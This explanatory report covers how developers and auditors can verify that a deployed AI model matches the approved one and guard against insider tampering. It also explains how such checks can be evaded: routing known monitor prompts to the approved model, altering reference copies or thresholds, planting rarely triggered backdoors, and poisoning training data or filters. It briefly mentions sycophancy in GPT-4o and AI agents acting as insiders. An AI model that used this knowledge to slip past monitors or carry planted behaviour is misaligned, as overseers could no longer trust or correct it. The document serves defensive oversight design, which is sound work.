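Hardware attestation reports don't necessarily identify the model being run, because software often loads the weights after the machine starts. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the processor's report contains measurements from startup, and the GPU's report shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip running in confidential mode. The measured software therefore has to check the weights' hash and refuse to load weights that don't match, and somebody has to review that software. Cai, Shi and colleagues add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that outsiders would also need open-source serving software and a trustworthy source for the expected hashes.

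Attestation is useful against insiders because an engineer who controls the host's operating system still can't alter the protected memory or forge the attestation report. It is much less useful against someone who can change the approved software or the list of acceptable measurements. A server with valid attestation will also process an altered system prompt sent from another machine, and a bug in the approved software won't invalidate the report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cautions that these protected environments were designed to resist software attacks, so they may not stop someone with physical access to the machine.

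The protection slows a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one GPU and found that protection reduced throughput by about 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 requests at once. The survey reports almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-weight model. Hardware support is the bigger obstacle. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation of this kind doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a company that serves one model on several types of chip could attest only some of its servers.

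### Why the same weights give different replies

Comparing the behaviour of the deployed and approved systems is not easy, because the same weights and prompt can give different replies. Most chatbots sample tokens at random, and replies can differ even when the software always picks the most probable token.

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU's order of addition depends on its design, its software and how many other users' requests are in the same batch. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other requests can also affect which parts a token reaches.

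These errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered one prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and gave 80 different replies. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, the outputs never matched exactly. A developer therefore needs a statistical test that allows for ordinary variation.

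### Comparing samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, provided the standard method. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference copy and to the service, then measures how far apart the two sets of replies are:

distance = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

S is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service, but a reference reply and a service reply match at only nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the two systems behave identically, the distance should be close to zero.

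To decide whether 6 is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool all the replies, then split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the systems differ. With this threshold, called the significance level, about one in 20 comparisons between identical systems will raise a false alarm.

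With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against altered models, mostly quantized or watermarked ones. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

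Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services did not match Meta's published weights at either of the precisions the researchers counted as acceptable. Some services were as far from the published weights as a different model would be. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses his role and says that the company did not know about the work before publication.

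These results are about companies hosting someone else's model, and cost-cutting or bad configuration could explain them. An insider might change only some replies, which is much harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large model and its 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version. On smaller models, it rarely worked even when all of them did. *API-TAIL* (2026) also treats partial substitution as the hard case, and warns that a test with a single reference set-up can wrongly flag a provider's legitimate settings as a different model.

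How much variation a test should allow depends on what the tester wants to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8% of the time. That suits a customer worried about being served a cheaper substitute. But a developer's approved version includes the sampling settings, so the developer needs a second test that flags unauthorised temperature changes.

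Token-by-token similarity is also a poor measure of what an agent does. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to how often an agent chooses each available tool. That could reveal a change in an agent's actions that barely affects its prose.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the one token the software picks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used them to build a very cheap monitor. It repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities. It then averages each token's log probability over the earlier samples and over the later ones, and averages the absolute differences across tokens. Shuffling the samples between the two groups shows how large a difference to expect from rounding alone.

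The table compares three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. AUC is the chance that a method scores a comparison involving an altered model higher than one between two samples of the same model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
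| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The monitor's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it costs far less. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods did poorly at detecting small adapters, which change the model much less. The benchmark altered only the weights, so it does not show how well the monitor would detect an edited system prompt, although Chauvin and colleagues expect it to detect one.

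They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses that customers' software calls) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which was confirmed. Two providers declined to share details, and two others did not reply. The monitor compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, so it could easily miss a prompt edit that someone reversed after three hours. At the prices above, sampling every minute would cost about $8 a year, so a developer has little reason to sample only hourly.

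Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that needs only text. It looks for prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied, and sends them at a temperature near zero. If two tokens have scores that differ by d, the sampling formula gives the higher one a probability of

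1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose a small change to the model moves d from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%, and a few dozen replies should be enough to detect it.

The researchers found such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only ones. The method detects that something has changed, but not what changed or whether anyone approved it, so a developer would have to compare each alarm with its own record of updates.

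### Recomputing real replies

If a monitor always sends the prompt "x", an insider who controls the router could easily recognise it and route that prompt to the approved model and all others to a different model. Karvonen and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it can check replies that the service has already given to real users.

The verifier needs the approved weights, the full prompt, the reply and the random seed, a number that determines all the random draws used in sampling. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number g to each token's score z and picks the highest total:

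token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T gᵢ

With the same seed, the verifier gets the same random numbers as the service and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how much higher its own token's total is than that of the service's token. Rounding could easily explain a difference between 8.31 and 8.30, but a difference between 8.31 and 5.20 probably has another cause.

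The verifier averages this gap over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on several kinds of hardware and set the threshold so that 1% of its batches would exceed it. They could then detect a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting lower precision in the stored calculations from earlier in the conversation took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Recomputing 5,000 tokens costs a cent or two at a few dollars per million.

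The more kinds of hardware the threshold has to allow for, the more an insider can change without raising an alarm. With one Qwen model, variation between GPUs was large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier could detect the change when it used the same hardware and software as the service. Karvonen and colleagues left another inference program out of this model's main tests because its ordinary differences were about as large as one of the faults they wanted to catch. Which differences to tolerate is therefore partly a policy decision, and whoever makes it can weaken the test.

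Recomputing replies with the approved weights should reveal an unapproved adapter, steering vector or token mask if the change has a large enough effect. It won't reveal an altered system prompt if the verifier copies the prompt from the server's log, because the approved weights would give much the same reply to the same altered prompt. To detect that change, the verifier has to rebuild the prompt from the approved template. Even then, the check would miss a false document supplied by the search tool.

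### Proofs for outsiders

Customers can't recompute replies from a model whose weights are secret. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a company show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. These proofs are still slow to produce. Song reports that one of the most efficient full systems takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the prompt.

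Proving only a sample of replies takes less computation than proving them all. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) imagine an auditor who poses as an ordinary customer and then demands proofs for its own requests. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each proof has a 1% chance of exposing a bad reply, about 3,000 proofs give a 95% chance of catching the provider. They report that their system reduces a service's throughput by less than 1%.

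But they assume a provider that cheats to save money and so has to cheat often. An insider with a political aim might alter one reply in 1,000, and the same calculation then requires about 300,000 proofs. Song's own system, described in a recent single-author preprint, also samples the computation. Its default settings accept a provider that replaces just under half the tokens in every reply, and Song states that it does not protect against small changes to the output. These systems may eventually provide good evidence against wholesale substitution, but neither offers much protection against rare, deliberate changes.

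### How many replies a rare behaviour needs

Suppose the approved version recommends a particular company without good reason in 0.1% of its replies, and a developer wants to know whether the deployed version does so in 0.2%. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of replies needed from *each* version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. In samples of that size, the developer would expect about 24 bad recommendations from the approved version and 47 from the other.

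That assumes a perfect judge. If an AI judge flags every bad recommendation but also 1% of ordinary replies, the two rates become about 1.1% and 1.2%, and the developer needs roughly 182,000 replies from each version. Testing for many behaviours also requires larger samples. A developer that checks 100 behaviours at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dividing the significance level by 100 corrects for this, but raises the number of replies needed from 23,500 to about 56,000.

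Knowing which subject to test helps much more. If the bad recommendations occur only in replies to questions about one industry, and those questions make up 1% of conversations, the rates within that subject are 10% and 20%. About 200 replies from each version would then be enough to detect the difference.

Counting replies can't reveal a behaviour whose trigger isn't in the sample, however large the sample is. If the trigger appears in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 23,500 conversations has only about a 2% chance of including it.

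Token probabilities might still reveal the change that installed the backdoor, because fine-tuning usually shifts the model's answers to unrelated prompts a little. A direct edit may shift those answers too little to notice, as with Tanveer's edit to Phi-2. And if the router sends only one customer's requests to an altered model, tests from any other account will reach only the approved version and won't detect the altered one.

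### Who can run each check

| Check | Developer | External auditor with access | Customer with only the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of loaded files | Yes | Yes, if allowed to inspect the servers | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, on supported chips | Yes, if given the expected measurements | Only if the developer offers it |
| Equality testing | Yes | Yes | For open models, or against the customer's own earlier samples |
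| Token-probability tracking | Yes | Yes | If the service returns probabilities |
| Near-tied prompts | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Recomputing replies | Yes | Yes, with the weights, prompts and seeds | For open models, with some control over sampling |
| Counting a rare behaviour | Yes | Yes | Possible, but slow and expensive |

Customers of a closed model can usually detect only changes made after they began monitoring the service. If an insider altered it before then, their reference sample already comes from the altered version. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers may also have little control over how the service samples its replies and no access to internal logs. The developer can run every check and has much better information, but its staff are also the people under suspicion.

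### When the checkers control the reference copy

All these checks compare the deployed system with a reference, such as a list of hashes, a set of saved replies or a second copy of the model. An insider who can change both the system and the reference can make them match. For example, if the same team runs the production servers and the reference server, one person might be able to load an altered checkpoint on both. Equality testing and recomputation would then pass, because both systems would be running the same weights.

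Cryptography alone can't establish that the deployed model is the approved one. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client recomputes chosen parts of a provider's work inside protected hardware and compares the results with recorded hashes. The provider computes those hashes, so a match can show that later calculations are consistent with the recorded model, but not that the recorded model is the approved one. For that, the client needs independent evidence from the time of approval.

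The test's threshold needs the same protection as the weights. If an engineer adds an altered configuration to the set of "honest" examples, the test becomes more tolerant of that alteration, and the new threshold could look like a sensible response to false alarms.

When the company approves a release, an external auditor could save its own reference without copying the weights. The reference would contain the approved hashes, a few thousand replies to prompts that the auditor keeps private, and the token probabilities for some of those replies. The auditor could later send the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. The company's staff couldn't alter the reference, and they would struggle to give the auditor special treatment if the prompts resembled normal traffic.

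## Two-person approval and change control

Checks on a deployed system compare it with the version the company approved. If one person can approve a change alone, an insider with that power can approve an altered version, and every later comparison will pass. Two-person approval blocks a change until a second authorised person agrees to it.

### From launch keys to dual authorisation

Armed forces adopted the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In American missile silos, two officers had to turn separate keys, placed too far apart for one person to reach both. Businesses use similar rules against fraud. A large payment may need two signatures, and the clerk who approves payments usually doesn't keep the accounts.

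The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, justifies requiring two people on the usual grounds that two are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. That seems right, but a careless approver can let a bad change through without colluding.

*Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, calls two-person approval "dual authorisation" and recommends it against insider threats. Each organisation chooses which actions the rule covers, so a company could truthfully say it uses dual authorisation even if it does not require it for changes to its training data.

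A related control covers changes to a system's components. *Dual Authorization*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires two people who each have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and it makes both accountable for the change. A manager who approves a grader but can't read its code doesn't meet that standard.

Staff who control access should not also control the audit logs, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces another control from that catalogue, under which two people must approve moving or deleting the logs. Without such rules, an insider who got round the approval system could also remove the evidence.

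### How software enforces the rule

A written policy can't stop someone whose system permissions let them ignore it, so software companies build the rule into their tools. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for protecting software against tampering. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added four levels for how an organisation manages its source code (SLSA, 2025).

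Level 1 requires only a version-control system. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, with records of who changed what, and Level 3 makes the system enforce the organisation's own rules. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the copy of the code used to build releases.

Under SLSA, an approval lapses if the author edits the change afterwards, and approval in one repository doesn't count in another. Administrators also need controls, because one of them could switch off the approval rule, add an unreviewed change and switch the rule back on.

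SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected funds to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

Reviewing the code achieves little if someone can build the release from a different copy. The build system should sign a record of the source it used, and whoever installs the program should reject it if that source is not the expected one. Even SLSA's highest build level doesn't protect against a malicious insider who runs the build system.

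Google blocks unapproved programs from running on Borg, the system that runs programs across its data centres. Google (2019) said that this had reduced its insider risk, and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process as of May 2024. An engineer other than the author reviews a change, and an isolated system builds the program and signs a record of its source. Borg then checks the program against a policy for that service before starting it, even if the requester is otherwise entitled to run the service.

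Settings supplied when a program is launched must also be reviewed. For a chatbot, the equivalent rule would cover sampling settings and feature flags. At least once a day, a further check looks for running programs that no longer comply.

An AI company would have to adapt this system. Google requires it for services that can reach user data or other sensitive information, and lets development jobs without such access run with fewer controls. A training job might count as development unless the company classified its training data as sensitive. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit iterative machine-learning work, where it uses other controls that it doesn't describe. That exception could cover much of the code an insider would want to change.

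### What the second person can inspect

The entries in this table are inferences from how each layer works, and the costs are rough guesses.

| Layer | What the second person approves | What they can usefully inspect | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and labels | Each delivery, edit or new filter | The supplier, a comparison by topic, and a sample | Moderate, because deliveries are large but not constant |
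| Reward configuration | Each changed weight or instruction to an AI judge | The whole edit, and a trial run's effect on behaviour | Low for the reading, high for the trial |
| RL environments | Each version, with its task data and grader | The code, and attempts that earned high rewards | High, because few people understand each one |
| Checkpoints | One exact file and the record of its inputs | Hashes, repeated merges and test results | Low, because releases are infrequent |
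| Serving settings | Any change outside an agreed range | The new value, and tests before and after | High if the rule covers every adjustment |
| System prompt | All the text the model will receive | Every changed line, and replies to test conversations | Low, except in an emergency |

An approver can judge a prompt change by reading it, but can check only whether the right process produced a checkpoint, because nobody can judge a checkpoint by looking at its weights. If someone poisoned the training data, two honest people can follow the approval rule fully and still sign the resulting checkpoint.

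SLSA gives the example of a picture file that contains a malicious message, which nobody can review because the review software shows only the file's raw contents. The remedy is to display the picture. An edit to 50,000 training examples raises the same problem, because a complete list of changed lines is too long to read in practice. A useful review page would show how the edit shifts the answers on each topic, which contributors supplied the changes, and which examples an AI monitor flagged as unusual.

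Researchers run experiments all the time and would probably find ways round a rule that made them wait for a colleague's approval before each one. Google enforces its policies when a program is about to run, because it is hard to write a rule before knowing where the program will run and what data it will access. An AI company could similarly let researchers experiment freely and require approval only for whatever enters a release. The training system would record the hash of every dataset, environment and reward configuration it used, and the release system would reject any checkpoint whose record included an unapproved item.

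If the company discovers an unapproved dataset after a long training run, the approver must either accept the data or throw away weeks of computing, and most people would feel some pressure to accept the data. For large runs, approval should therefore come before training starts, and another check at release should confirm that the run used only what the approvers saw.

Serving settings need a different compromise, because engineers have to move traffic between machines when one fails. Two people could approve a range of settings in advance, and one engineer could then make changes alone within that range. The approved range should never include loading an adapter or sending one customer's requests to another model.

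### Banerjee and Aarne's proposals

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise dataset changes, data filter updates and model releases. Their write-once storage and transformation logs support these approvals, since an insider can't quietly replace a dataset after a colleague has reviewed it. For each release, they also want independent confirmation that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and a log of who approved the release, what tests the company ran and how it intends the model to behave.

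The filters should have this protection because they control which examples reach the model. An insider could replace a good filter with a worse one, or tamper with its development, to let poisoned examples through. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing filters by planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch.

If a filter normally catches 95 of every 100 planted samples but catches only 80 one week, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a filter that someone has weakened on one subject could still catch all the samples about other subjects. The planted samples therefore have to cover many subjects, and the people who maintain the filter should not know which samples are planted.

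Some of the proposals are expensive. A full history of a model's training might include a snapshot of the weights at every step. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 32-billion-weight model takes 64 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would need 6,400 terabytes, not counting the gradients and other records. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the storage problem and call for research into cheaper methods. They also suggest making training repeatable, so that an auditor could check a run by rerunning it.

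They would also divide the filters among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. They admit that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who see everything. It could also weaken review, since a reviewer who knows only one filter can't tell whether a change opens a gap between two of them.

Banerjee and Aarne say that the friction from many of these measures keeps companies from adopting them. A company is probably more likely to keep a rule that covers a few consequential changes than one that covers every change.

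### Protection against theft is not enough

The best-known security framework for AI models comes from a RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, and mainly addresses the theft of model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular, the report identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the levels informally. A company at Level 1 can fend off amateurs, Level 3 is meant to protect against organised cybercriminals or insiders, and Level 5 is for a company that a state has made its priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3, but stressed that no company says so publicly. If the guess was right, most of them had not yet fully reached the level meant to protect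 against insiders.

RAND advises companies to let fewer people access the weights, run insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to test their defences. In a separate list of controls, RAND recommends encrypting the weights and restricting access to them, mainly to prevent theft and copying. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to research know-how, where the concern is also disclosure.

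Reducing the number of people with access helps against both theft and alteration. Beyond that, preventing theft requires limits on who can read or copy a file, while preventing alteration requires limits on who can write to it. An inference engineer needs read access to load the weights, but the company can still deny them permission to overwrite the file. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights would not stop a researcher from editing a grader.

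The two aims can also conflict. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping several copies of the training data in different places, so that damage to one copy can't destroy the original record, but each extra copy gives a thief another target.

### What developers say, and what the law asks

In May 2025, Anthropic said that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights, as part of measures aimed mainly at preventing theft. Google's system for approving changes covers production software. xAI promised stricter review of prompt edits after an employee got round the existing review, but outsiders can't confirm that it followed through.

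OpenAI's recent measures mostly aim to contain its models. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes isolated workloads, continuous security testing, and monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Such monitoring could catch an AI agent acting as an insider, but probably not an employee who used ordinary permissions to edit a preference dataset. The article doesn't mention two-person approval, but that is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't require it internally.

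These statements leave open whether anyone at the four companies could alter a dataset or a grader alone. A company could answer that by publishing a list of the changes its systems won't accept from one person, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

The law has already pushed companies towards such controls in finance. Google's financial reporting systems must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate accounting, and Google says its deployment checks automated many tasks that its compliance staff used to do by hand.

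The rules for AI are looser. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law is unusual in covering alteration as well as theft, but it lets developers choose the method and applies to weights, so it might not cover a poisoned dataset. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to plan for insider threats and document the system prompt. Neither requires companies to get two approvals for a change to training data.

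### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, 9% of bad changes (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. But if they miss mostly the same changes, for example because neither understands a certain kind of grader, nearly 30% will get past both.

Most pairs are presumably somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a fraction p of bad changes, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

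P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 30% of covert changes and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 19.5% of them, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. The company would therefore gain more from a second reviewer with different knowledge than from another member of the author's team. For a new reward weight, one reviewer might check the code while the other checks how the model's answers changed.

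The calculation also assumes that people review as carefully in pairs as they would alone. If knowing that a colleague is also checking makes each reviewer miss 50% instead of 30%, the pair misses 25% even when their mistakes are independent, which is only slightly less than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

An insider may also get more than one attempt. If a pair of reviewers misses 9% of bad changes and treats every one it catches as an honest mistake, an insider who submits ten different bad changes has a 61% chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore record rejected changes and look for patterns in who submits them.

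### Emergencies

A strict two-person rule can do harm when a model is misbehaving and the second approver is asleep. NIST warns organisations to consider this risk where safety depends on an immediate response. A ban on all night-time changes would have blocked both OpenAI's first correction to GPT-4o's flattery, made late on a Sunday night, and the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m.

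Google lets a developer bypass its checks in an emergency. The developer must give a reason, which the system records with a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team as well as the team that owns the service, so a developer can't rely on friendly colleagues to ignore the alert. The daily check still looks for programs started this way.

An AI company could narrow the bypass so that one person could restore an earlier approved version, but anything new would need a second person, even at night. The restored version would have to be complete, because xAI's July 2025 fault happened when an update brought old instructions back into a newer system. If new text can't wait for a second person, the emergency change could expire automatically. NIST similarly recommends that systems automatically disable emergency accounts after a set time, rather than leaving this to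 an administrator.

### Collusion

Two-person approval relies on the two people not colluding. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, part of an earlier draft, describes two trusted people as a "proxy" for what the organisation intends. The current version still doesn't address collusion, reviewers fooled by disguised code, or reviewers who approve without looking. It does suggest, though, that an organisation worried about collusion could require more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns.

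NIST suggests rotating the approvers. If the system also picks the reviewer at random, an insider can't choose a friend to review each change. But reviewers need enough expertise to understand the change, and a company may have only three people who understand a particular environment. Rotating among them gives little protection if they share an office. In that case, a reviewer from another team could at least check the change's effects, even if they can't follow every line.

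### When AI agents write most of the changes

AI agents now write most of the code at some developers, and human reviewers may not be able to keep up. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If two people had to review all the agents' work, each employee would have to review an average of 11.4 agent-days of it every workday, on top of doing their own work.

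SLSA points out that if a team merges 60 changes an hour, a reviewer has about a minute before the code under review is out of date. It suggests collecting approved changes in a separate branch and merging them together later. This gives reviewers more time per batch but doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that overloaded reviewers either approve work without checking it properly or hand the review to other AI agents. The pressure on reviewers grows as the rest of the work gets faster. If human review takes up 10% of a process and agents make the rest instantaneous, the process can run at most ten times as fast. Halving the review time would then double the speed, so a manager trying to beat competitors has a strong reason to cut it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human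 input.

Rushed reviews can also cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If overwork raises each person's miss rate from 30% to 60%, two independent reviewers will both miss 36% of problems, more than the 30% missed by one reviewer with enough time.

AI reviewers can read every change, but they shouldn't count as the second person. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human and warns about one actor controlling several accounts. An engineer who tells an agent to write a change and then approves it has acted alone, whatever name the system records as the author. SLSA allows exceptions for trusted software only if no single person can influence its code or identity. A general-purpose agent that follows an employee's instructions would not qualify.

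If copies of the same model write and review a change, they probably share many blind spots, and perhaps the same planted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government customers buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. An AI company could also use other developers' models as reviewers, although it may not want to show its code to a competitor's model. Humans would then approve the changes that matter most, such as edits to graders, datasets and the approval system itself.

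### When an executive directs both reviewers

A chief executive who wants a covert change can tell one employee to write it and another to approve it. The system will record two approvals, and the change will comply with the rule. SLSA says it can't directly protect customers from a producer that sets out to harm them, so they need some other reason to trust the company. The reasons it suggests include legal penalties and the risk to the company's reputation, both of which depend on somebody finding out.

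An outside auditor makes discovery more likely, especially if the auditor receives records as the company creates them. SLSA recommends publishing hashes of build records in a log run by a third party, where nobody can alter them. An AI company could do this for its approvals without revealing what they contain. If an executive later ordered staff to rewrite the internal log, its hashes would no longer match the published ones. The company could also split control of the full log between its security team and the auditor, so that neither could delete entries alone. Splitting control between two people who both report to the chief executive would satisfy NIST's wording but give very little protection, because the chief executive could order both of them to delete entries.

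A log shows who approved a change but not why. Banerjee and Aarne's idea of recording the model's intended behaviour helps here. Suppose an executive describes a new reward weight as a way to make answers shorter, and an auditor later finds that it makes the model favour the company's investors. The auditor still can't prove the motive, but has a written explanation to test and a named person to question.

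The auditor may never learn which change to examine unless an employee reports it. A reviewer under pressure from the chief executive needs a way to report that pressure outside the executive's chain of command, with protection against dismissal. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but a model that quietly favours one company might not qualify as a catastrophic risk. A developer could address this by promising in employment contracts that staff may report any concealed change to the auditor. The promise would be more useful if the auditor answered to the board or a regulator instead of the executive whose orders it might have to investigate.
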